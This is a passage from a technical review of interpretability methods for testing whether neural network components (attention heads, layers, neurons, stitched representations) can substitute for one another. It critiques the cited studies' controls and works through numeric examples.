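A substitute can come from outside the model. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced parts of attention heads with short Python programs. For each token, a head calculates how much weight to give to the other tokens, then uses these weights to combine information from them. The programs only calculate the weights, and the original head still determines what information it takes from each token.

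Hayes and colleagues showed a language model examples of a head's attention weights and asked it to write a program that predicts them from the text. They scored each program by its overlap with the real weights. To compute the overlap, they paired each real weight with its prediction, then divided the sum of the smaller weights in each pair by the sum of the larger ones. If the real weights on two tokens are 0.8 and 0.2 and the program predicts 0.6 and 0.4, the overlap is (0.6 + 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67.

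For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2, the best match was a program written for a different head. Many heads therefore have attention patterns simple enough for one program to fit several. But heads with the same pattern can still pass on different information, which may be why similar attention maps didn't predict whether one head could substitute for another in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

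Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in the running models with the programs, starting with the heads whose patterns the programs matched best. They could replace 30% to 40% of the heads without a significant loss of accuracy on six multiple-choice tests. They conclude that the programs capture almost all of the function of up to that share of heads.

Their own control experiments don't support such a strong conclusion. In one, they deleted the same heads in the same order instead of replacing them. GPT-2 did almost as well on the tests with heads deleted as with programs in their place until about half the heads were gone. The same was true of TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) until about a third were gone. In these two models, that covers most of the range in which the programs seemed to succeed.

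Perplexity is a more sensitive measure. It is the exponential of the model's average prediction error in nats, so a model with a perplexity of 12 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. In GPT-2 and a Llama model with three billion parameters, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted.

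Hayes and colleagues suggest that many of the heads they replaced first are attention sinks, which give nearly all their weight to the first token. Such heads are easy to replace because they contribute little. The heads replaced later are better evidence for the programs, because deleting those heads did more harm than replacing them with programs.

Another control gave each head a program from the wrong category, such as one that follows grammatical links instead of one that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time 5% to 10% of the heads had been changed. Even an idle head can cause this much damage when it receives the wrong weights, so the increase doesn't show that those heads were important.

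Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.99 to the first token, which contributes 0.1, and 0.01 to another token, which contributes 5. The head adds 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.149, so deleting it causes an error of 0.149. Replacing it with a wrong program that puts all the weight on the other token adds 5, an error of 4.851, which is over 30 times as large. Deletion is therefore the more informative control. Hayes and colleagues also acknowledge that their categories overlap, so some of the "wrong" programs may have resembled the right ones.

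### Copying a layer or changing its position

Garcia tested whole layers, both by copying weights and by exchanging positions, and calls the resulting KL divergence the swap-KL distance. The two tests can give different results, and neither shows whether a layer can be deleted.

In the toy models below, two layers each add a fixed vector to a stream that starts at (0, 0).

| Intervention | Layers add (3, 0) and (0, 5) | Layers add (4, 0) and (4, 0) |
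|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 5) | (8, 0) |
| Exchange positions | (3, 5) | (8, 0) |
| Copy the second layer over the first | (0, 10) | (8, 0) |
| Delete the first layer | (0, 5) | (4, 0) |

The first pair of layers passes the exchange test perfectly, although the two layers have nothing in common. The second pair passes both tests because its layers are identical, but deleting one still halves the result, so interchangeable layers are not necessarily dispensable.

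The results for real models varied widely. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, which form 276 pairs. Copying changed its predictions by less than 0.05 nats for 18 of the pairs, most of them in the early and middle layers, but by more than 2 nats for every pair that included the first or last layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the change was below 0.05 nats for 27 of the 31 neighbouring pairs. In Qwen3-8B, the smallest change among the 102 pairs tested was 0.171 nats.

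Exchanging positions was much less disruptive in Qwen, where 18 pairs fell below 0.10. For layers 25 and 26, copying changed the output by 0.334 nats and exchanging changed it by 0.056. The order of these two layers matters fairly little, but neither is a good substitute for the other. In Pythia-1.4B, the average difference between the two tests for neighbouring layers grew from 0.034 nats before training to 0.403 at the end, which suggests that the layers become more specialised during training.

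Two components that pass the copying test may still not be substitutes. In GPT-2 Medium, layers 4 and 5 were the most similar pair, with a distance of only 0.036 nats. We can use Garcia's perplexity measurements to compare copying these layers with deleting them.

| Intervention in GPT-2 Medium | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 19.19 |
| Delete layer 5 | 20.17 |
| Copy layer 4 into layer 5's slot | 20.45 |
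| Delete layer 4 | 20.26 |
| Copy layer 5 into layer 4's slot | 20.25 |

Replacing layer 5 with layer 4 did more damage than deleting layer 5. The recovered share, calculated from perplexity, is 1 − 1.26/0.98 = −0.29, and it is 0.01 when layer 5 replaces layer 4. The pair passed because deleting either layer does little damage, not because one layer can do the other's work. Garcia's tests of single heads have a similar problem. Copying one head's weights between similar layers changed the output by less than 0.005 nats in all 80 cases, but Garcia did not test deleting the heads, so they may matter little to the output.

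Engineers sometimes merge layers by averaging their weights. When Garcia put the average of layers 4 and 5 in both slots, the output moved by 1.85 nats, 51 times as far as copying moved it. Layers can behave similarly without having similar weights. For instance, two layers could contain the same two neurons in opposite order. Either layer would work in the other's place, but averaging their weights position by position would produce two identical neurons that each blend the original two.

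### Choosing layers to delete

Garcia compared several methods for choosing three layers to prune from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, measuring how much perplexity increased after the layers were deleted. One method used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of activations vary across inputs. Another, SLEB, removes layers one at a time and measures the effect of further deletions after each step.

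| Method of choosing three layers | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Position exchange | 10.2% | 40.3% |
| Copying | 48.1% | 39.1% |
| CKA | 24.3% | – |
| SLEB | 11.2% | 28.3% |
| Random choice | 17.2% | 40.4% |

In Qwen, position exchange seems to be a far better guide to which layers to delete than copying or CKA. However, the 10.2% figure comes from a version restricted to layers 15 to 21. Spreading the choices out raised perplexity by 15.3%, little better than the random choice. In Llama, the two tests tied, and both clearly beat the random choice with one or five layers deleted, but only marginally with three.

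The layers deleted from Qwen also don't match the published distances. According to Garcia's description, the procedure first deletes the layer with the smallest distance to any other. For copying, the closest pair was layers 15 and 17, so one of these should have gone first, but the procedure deleted layer 32. For exchange, the closest pair was 25 and 26, but it deleted layer 17. These choices may have come from an earlier round of measurements with fewer prompts, which Garcia mentions. Until someone resolves the mismatch, the gap between 10% and 48% is weak evidence about which test is the better guide. Exchange also did better in Pythia-1.4B, with an increase of 61.8% against 172.0% for copying.

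In another of Garcia's experiments, however, copying predicted the damage from deleting layers better than exchange did. Garcia correlated each pair's distance with the damage from deleting one of its two layers, using whichever deletion did less damage. The rank correlation was 0.78 for copying and 0.62 for exchange in Qwen, and 0.64 and 0.48 in Pythia-1.4B. When Garcia scored individual layers instead of pairs, both tests predicted the damage from deletion better than CKA did.

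For GPT-2 Medium, the same correlation was −0.229 for copying, which means that deletion tended to do more damage for pairs of layers with smaller distances. Garcia interprets the result the opposite way, as a sign that deleting more similar layers does less damage. Either the sign is a mistake or the result contradicts the paper's interpretation. The method of scoring pairs could produce a negative correlation. For example, a pair that includes the first layer has a large distance, but its score uses the damage from deleting the other layer, which may be small.

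Garcia also states that exchanging two layers disturbed the output no more than copying in any pair tested. This was not true of the small models that Garcia trained from scratch. In two models with 152 million parameters, exchange disturbed the output on average about 1.25 times as much as copying. The claim holds better for neighbouring layers, where the median ratios were 0.35 and 0.56, than for layers three apart, where they were 1.16 and 1.24. Exchange keeps both layers' computations but moves both layers to unfamiliar positions, while copying puts only one layer's weights in a new position. As the distance grows, the harm from moving the second layer may outweigh the benefit of keeping both.

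### Connecting half of one model to half of another

A direct replacement can fail only because two components represent the same information in different formats. Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, allows for this by adding a simple translation. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general method for comparing networks. They join the early layers of network B to the late layers of network A with a small trainable layer s, called the stitch:

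stitched model(x) = late layers of A( s( early layers of B(x) ) )

Both networks stay frozen while the stitch is trained. The stitching penalty is the stitched model's error minus A's error. The stitch has to be simple, usually a linear map, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. Bansal and colleagues checked this by stitching an untrained network into a trained one, and the penalty was high.

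The penalty was at most about 3 percentage points for image classifiers trained from different random starts, and at most about 5 when one network was trained with labels and the other without. Bansal and colleagues took this as support for the idea that successful networks learn similar representations. CKA results often differed, with scores between 0.35 and 0.9 for the networks trained with and without labels.

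The formula for CKA explains how the two methods can disagree. For representations φ and σ, its linear version is

CKA = ‖Cov(φ, σ)‖² / (‖Cov(φ)‖ × ‖Cov(σ)‖)

where Cov is a table of covariances and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For single numbers, CKA is just the squared correlation. Suppose φ is one useful number with variance 1, and σ contains the same number plus three independent noise values, also with variance 1. The numerator is 1, ‖Cov(φ)‖ is 1 and ‖Cov(σ)‖ is √4 = 2, so CKA is 0.5. But a stitch can discard the noise, so σ can replace φ perfectly. CKA is also the same in both directions, whereas a representation may work well in another's place even if the reverse fails.

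Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) raised doubts about stitching in *Model Stitching*. They found that in small image networks they could stitch a late layer of one network into a much earlier position in another and still get high accuracy. They suggested that the stitch was finding a representation that happened to give similar results but differed from the one the second network normally receives at that position.

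Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this suspicion with networks known to rely on different information. In their pictures of digits, each digit always had its own background colour. A network trained to recognise only colour stitched successfully into one trained to recognise only shape. Colour and shape agreed on all the available data, just as the plural subject and the nearest plural noun did.

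They then trained one network on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a network trained on grey digits, using colour patches to train and test the stitch. The stitched model classified the colours with 100% accuracy, although none of the patches contained a digit. The stitch only had to map each colour to activations that the second network already classified as a particular digit.

Stitching can produce high accuracy even from random noise, if the noise forms clusters. Smith and colleagues generated a random centre for each class, scattered points around it, and stitched these points into a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy was below 5% at the two earliest positions but 97% at the next and 100% after that, compared with 76% for the intact network on real photographs. They think the most likely explanation is that stitching succeeds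 when the first representation separates the classes well, whatever information it uses to do so.

The colour and noise experiments are harsher than ordinary stitching because they train the stitch on a task the second network never learned. Still, they show that a successful stitch doesn't prove that two representations contain the same information. A failed stitch is also ambiguous, since training may have missed a translation that exists.

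An alternative is to train the stitch to reproduce the second network's normal activations at that point, instead of the right labels. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) examines this approach, called direct matching. It is harder to satisfy by accident, but *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) points out that it can be too strict, because it penalises differences that later layers ignore.

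Athanasiadis and colleagues propose changing the training images instead. For each original image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first network represents both images almost identically. They train the stitch on these artificial images, using the second network's responses as the target, and test it on ordinary images.

If the first network responds only to colour, for example, an artificial image may have the right colour but no recognisable digit. A second network that relies on shape will then respond differently to it than to the original. The stitch can no longer learn which colour goes with which digit, so it fails on the ordinary images. In these experiments, networks that relied on different cues no longer appeared misleadingly similar. Networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images were also less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching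 experiments had suggested.

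## How can a claim of interchangeability be tested?

A stitched model can succeed because the stitch learned a shortcut, and a copied layer can pass because the model barely needed the original. A convincing test has to rule out such explanations one at a time. The example below uses the two plural-sensitive neurons, A and B, with invented measurements. Both neurons are in the same layer, and a probe does equally well with either.

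### Stating the claim and choosing candidates

A testable claim specifies the components, the kind of replacement, the inputs and the largest acceptable damage. Here the claim is that, on short sentences such as "The keys", either neuron's activation can replace the other's with at most 0.10 nats of damage. Setting this limit in advance helps because an experimenter who chooses it afterwards can make almost any pair pass. Li set the limit and two of the three controls before scoring the main settings.

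A layer with 1,000 neurons contains almost 500,000 pairs, so the next step is a screen that takes little compute, such as Li's comparison of what two features add to a layer. The weights can also help identify possible backups in later layers. Ahmad and colleagues measured how well the direction a core neuron adds matches the directions a later component reads. The match predicted how strongly the component responded to the core, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in four models, but not whether the component supported or opposed the core.

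A screen can only suggest candidates. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched 22 features to those of a good autoencoder and a degraded one. In the degraded autoencoder, 17 of the matches never fired when their feature appeared alone, so deleting them changed nothing. Two matches in the good autoencoder did the same, although both had a cosine similarity to their feature above 0.9999. Li excluded most such cases by using only features that were active on enough images and had a measurable effect when deleted.

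### Deleting one neuron, then both

Suppose deleting A costs 0.02 nats and deleting B costs 0.03. Perhaps neither neuron does much, or perhaps each covers for the other. Deleting both can distinguish these cases. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski subtracts the separate effects from the joint one:

excess = damage from deleting both − damage from deleting A − damage from deleting B

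If deleting both neurons raises the loss by 0.60 nats, the excess is 0.60 − 0.02 − 0.03 = 0.55. Deleting B raises the loss by only 0.03 while A is present, but by 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58 once A is gone. Likewise, the increase from deleting A grows from 0.02 to 0.57 once B is gone. This is the pattern of mutual backup, in which deleting either neuron alone has little effect but deleting both has a much larger one.

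If A did nothing, deleting both neurons would have the same effect as deleting B alone, 0.03. If the neurons only shared a cause, with A helping to choose the verb and B helping to choose a later pronoun, their effects would add up to roughly 0.05.

Some excess can appear even when neither neuron backs up the other. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift in the model's scores. Ablating two neurons that independently push the scores in the same direction could therefore do joint damage of (√0.02 + √0.03)², or about 0.10 nats. That would be an excess of 0.05 nats, far below the 0.55 in the example.

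Another possibility is that deleting any two neurons from the layer disrupts the model, even if deleting one does not. To test this, the experimenter pairs A with random neurons from the same layer, deletes each pair, and does the same with B. If deleting one of these pairs typically raises the loss by about 0.03 nats, the increase of 0.60 is specific to A and B.

### Substituting in both directions

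The excess shows that either neuron is enough when it acts through its own connections, but not that one neuron's activation would work in place of the other's, as interchangeability requires. The two activations might differ in scale, for instance.

Deleting one neuron does only 0.02 or 0.03 nats of damage, so it is hard to measure how well the other substitutes for it. The experimenter can instead delete both neurons and write one's recorded activation into the other's slot.

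| Intervention | Damage in nats | Share of the joint damage repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Delete both | 0.60 | – |
| Delete both, then write A's activation into B's slot | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Delete both, then write B's activation into A's slot | 0.45 | 0.25 |

A can replace B within the limit of 0.10 nats, but B cannot replace A. So the neurons back each other up, but they are not interchangeable in the sense claimed. An experimenter who stopped after the joint deletion would not have found that the replacement works in only one direction.

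The reverse error is also possible. In a replaceable pair, deleting the standby component along with the active one does no extra damage, so the excess is about zero, and only substituting the standby component for the active one can show that it works.

### New inputs and several substitutions

A and B may be interchangeable only on the test data, so the experimenter repeats the substitution on other sentences, such as "The key to the cabinets". Suppose that deleting both neurons raises the loss on these sentences by 0.50 nats, and that writing A's activation into B's slot reduces this increase only to 0.48. The repaired share then falls from 0.90 to 0.04, and the claim that A can replace B holds only for short sentences.

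Finally, anyone who wants to remove several neurons has to test the substitutions together, as Hayes and colleagues did with their programs for attention heads. Replacing neuron B, C or D alone with neuron A might do 0.05 nats of damage each time, but replacing all three at once might do 0.40, because later layers may depend on the differences between them.

### Choosing the controls

Intervening on random components shows how much damage to expect from an arbitrary intervention of the same size, but a few random draws can be misleading. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compared the neurons associated with each of 16 concepts with 320 random sets of the same size. At the end of training, intervening on eight of the 16 groups did more damage than intervening on any random set. The damage from random sets varied widely because a few included neurons on which the model relies heavily. The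 number of draws also limits the strength of the evidence, since 320 random sets cannot give a p-value below 1/321, or about 0.3%.

A random set can also overlap with the set under test. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examined a group of 443 of a model's 1,024 heads. No control group with the same number of heads in each layer could avoid overlapping with it. The control shared 222 heads with the original group and removed 90.5% of the effect, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the original group is special.

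The control for a substitution test is to use a random neuron's activation in place of A's. If the experimenter tunes the strength of the real substitute, the random one needs the same tuning. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, even randomly chosen heads repaired at least about a fifth of the damage after tuning.

A harder control is a neuron that the screen did not select but that correlates with A as strongly as B does. If this neuron replaces A equally well, B has no special relation to A, and the correlation alone may explain B's success. If it fails, the correlation isn't the whole explanation.

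For features from two autoencoders, Li's shuffled matches are a cleaner control than the autoencoders with random directions, because shuffling changes only the pairing. At layer 6 of DINOv2, the autoencoders with random directions also had more features active at a time than the trained ones (about 1,177, compared with 552) and reconstructed the layer less accurately.

Substituting activations from other inputs can show whether a substitution transfers the subject's grammatical number or only a constant, like the one Yavuz found in the capital-city neurons. If it transfers number, putting A's activation from a plural sentence into B's slot in a singular sentence should shift the model towards a plural verb, while an activation from another singular sentence should not.

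The result may still depend on the ablation method. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits worked slightly better on the band of inputs from which the experimenters had extracted them. This advantage was significant in every model when they filled the rest of the network with values from other inputs. It was not significant in any model when they used averages, and it vanished when they used zeros. The paper attributes the advantage to the replacement values, not to real specialisation.

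### Testing the tests on a known network

Nobody knows the true relations between the parts of a trained model, so Tomaszewski built networks with 24 components whose relations were known but hidden from a learning program. Each network contained three redundant pairs, two replaceable pairs and three complementary pairs, in which both members must be active for either to contribute. If deleting either member of a complementary pair causes a loss of 0.20 and deleting both also causes a loss of 0.20, the excess is −0.20.

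The program could delete each component on its own, delete 56 of the 276 possible pairs, and try eight substitutions. It then had to identify the relations, including some it had not tested. The scores below are averages over 20 networks. A score of 1 means all the true pairs ranked above all the others.

| Relation | Score with pair deletions and substitutions | Score from single deletions |
|---|---|---|
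| Redundant pairs | 0.541 | 0.011 |
| Replaceable pairs | 0.746 | 0.064 |
| Complementary pairs | 0.016 | 0.011 |

The baseline is easy to beat on redundancy. It assumes that single effects add up, so it predicts an excess of zero for every pair and can only rank them at random. With three redundant pairs among 276, random ranking scores 3/276, or 0.011. A score of 0.541 is still far above chance, and the program correctly predicted a positive excess for 58 of 60 redundant pairs.

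It found almost no complementary pairs, and got the sign of their excess right in only 18.3% of cases. The failure was in predicting untested interactions, not in joint deletion itself, because Tomaszewski had checked that deleting the true pairs produced the expected pattern in every network.

In another experiment, testing 56 pair deletions instead of 4 cut the average error on untested pairs from 0.0335 to 0.0148. But a method can predict most pair deletions accurately and still miss the backups, because most pairs don't interact. In the main experiment, simply adding the effects of the two single deletions gave an average error of 0.004 on typical pairs, against 0.027 for the program. On pairs chosen because they do interact, adding gave an error of 0.054, against 0.028 for the program.

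### The average contribution and the smallest one

With more than two components, a component's importance depends on which others are present. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, averages a component's contribution over every order in which the components could be added. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) takes the minimum instead, because a redundant component can have a large average contribution.

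A's contribution depends on whether B is present. When both are deleted, restoring A reduces the damage from 0.60 to 0.03, a contribution of 0.57. When B is present, restoring A contributes only 0.02.

| Neuron | Contribution when added first | Contribution when added second | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.295 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.305 | 0.03 |

The averages give the two neurons almost equal credit and don't suggest that either is dispensable. The minimums do, but only for one neuron at a time, since deleting both still worsens the result by 0.60. A minimum near zero also doesn't identify which component compensates for the deleted neuron, so it measures redundancy, not substitutability.

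Zheng and Raskutti's method assumes null monotonicity, which means that a component that adds nothing to one set of components also adds nothing to any larger set containing that set. The minimum is then zero exactly when deleting the component from the complete set has no effect, so a single deletion would give the same answer if measurements were perfect. The method's advantage is its stability when measurements are noisy. In simulations with a mostly linear relationship, its selections from repeated samples had an average overlap of 0.98, compared with 0.71 for a method that leaves out one variable at a time.

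Self-repair can break the assumption. Suppose B can perform A's function, but a third component, C, suppresses B. Adding A contributes nothing when only B is present, but restores the behaviour when C is present too. A's minimum contribution is zero, so the method would label it redundant, although deleting A from the complete model would destroy the behaviour. Zheng and Raskutti acknowledge that strong redundancy, nonlinear interactions and reorganisation after ablation can violate the assumption. They mainly study how to choose variables for statistical prediction, where the assumption is easier to justify.

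### A head whose state did not transfer

Researchers often infer a component's role from several kinds of evidence at once. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke tested how far such evidence goes in three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. A head, or group of heads, had to pass four tests:

- Necessity. Deleting it damages one kind of task more than others.
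- Decodability. A probe can read information about the task from its activation.
- Reversal. Restoring its own activation on the same prompt repairs the damage.
- Transfer. Moving its activation to another prompt makes the model perform the first prompt's operation.

One case in a Qwen model looked promising. Deleting five heads did 1.875 nats of damage on questions about adding and subtracting times, but at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. For the leading head, restoring the activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved this head's activation from a time-addition prompt to a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, which could suggest that the head carries an instruction to add.

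The control ruled out that interpretation. When both prompts involved the same operation, moving the activation raised the corresponding score by 1.338 nats, and the scores of implausible answers rose too. The activation seems to carry general information about the prompt it came from rather than a specific instruction to add. Quirke also used pairs of prompts with the same answer but different operations, to check whether an activation merely promotes a familiar answer.

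Eight heads or groups of heads passed the first three tests, but none passed the fourth. Some had almost no effect on the new prompt, and one head in a Llama model lowered the relevant score by 0.21 nats. The full set of controls covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task.

A failed transfer doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the test may not be sensitive enough. Quirke checked this with a known reusable state. The state raised success on comparison questions from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but it never overrode an explicit instruction to do something else. In a small network trained on addition and subtraction, one of three training runs produced a state that could override the instruction. In that run, the intervention raised success from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random control.

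The experiment matters for interchangeability even though it never replaced one head with another. The claim that both heads select addition is a reason to expect that one can replace the other only if their activations do select addition. Necessity, decodability and reversal did not establish that even one head's activations select addition.

### Comparing whole algorithms

Two models may use the same algorithm even if none of their parts are interchangeable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a criterion for this. Two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements either one also implements the other.

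Nobody can list every such model, so they estimate equivalence with a score called congruity. They first create variants of each model by altering parts outside its known circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then check whether the model's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If p₁ and p₂ are the fractions of trials in which each model is closer to its own variant,

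congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

If the two models are indistinguishable by this comparison, p₁ and p₂ are each about 0.5 and the score is about 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

The congruity score was tested on transformers built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its elements. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the task of choosing between the names Mary and John, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, consistent with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

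The score has two weaknesses as evidence of equivalence. If a model's variants differ from it as much as an unrelated model does, the score will be high for the wrong reason. The score also depends on identifying the circuit correctly. The identified circuit could miss a dormant backup, and altering that backup would change how the model responds to damage. A high score may therefore justify studying a small model in place of a larger one, but not moving a component between them.

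### When an intervention opens a new path

A substitution can push activations outside their normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls a part of the network a hidden pathway if it is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output during an intervention. Some departures are harmless, but others can activate a hidden pathway and make a substitute succeed through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

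In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that this can happen when researchers patch only a subspace, meaning the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs y = 2h₂ + h₃. The value h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ is always zero on real inputs.

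| Case | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 1, with h₃ patched from x = 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 1, patched from x = 5 along the sum of h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch raises h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5 and leaves h₁ − h₂ at 1, which sets h₂ to 2, a value it never takes on a real input. The sum differs between the inputs because of h₁, but the patch affects the output through h₂. The output changes exactly as if the experimenter had patched h₃.

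They report a similar case in GPT-2 small. On the Mary and John task, they searched the MLP in layer 8 for a direction that encodes the order of the names. Patching along this direction reduced the gap between the two names' scores by 46.7%, although patching the whole MLP slightly increased the gap. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with reductions of 140.7% before and 127.5% after. A reduction above 100% means the model now scores the other name higher, on average.

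Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that a direction the model uses can contain a part that later weights ignore, so the check can reject sound explanations. Their example is h₃ in the toy network. When they keep only the part of its direction that affects the output, patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

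This figure depends on the length of the vector used for patching. The remaining part of the direction is shorter than the original, and Wu and colleagues patch with the shortened vector, while Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length 1. Rescaling the vector to length 1 gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes. But the suspicious direction passes too, because a network with a single output has only one direction that affects that output. So we can't tell from the toy network whether the check works in larger models.

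The reply's other objections are harder to dismiss. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the method failed to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components contribute to the answer in this circuit, so one can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. Wu and colleagues also argue that a 50% reduction in the gap could mean a change in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true in principle, but the average gap here corresponded to odds of about 33 to 1, and reducing it by 46.7% would leave odds of about 6 to 1. In a second experiment, on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a direction may not work for any other fact.

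The dispute is partly about what counts as a component. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that choosing different axes in the toy network would make the suspicious direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that in a real transformer, the new axes would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. Neither side disputes the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found that patching changed the answer in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and about 4% in the MLP.

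The practical precaution is to compare each activation substituted into A or B with the values that neuron normally takes. Converting the scale first helps, but A's new value may still never occur together with the current values of the other neurons.
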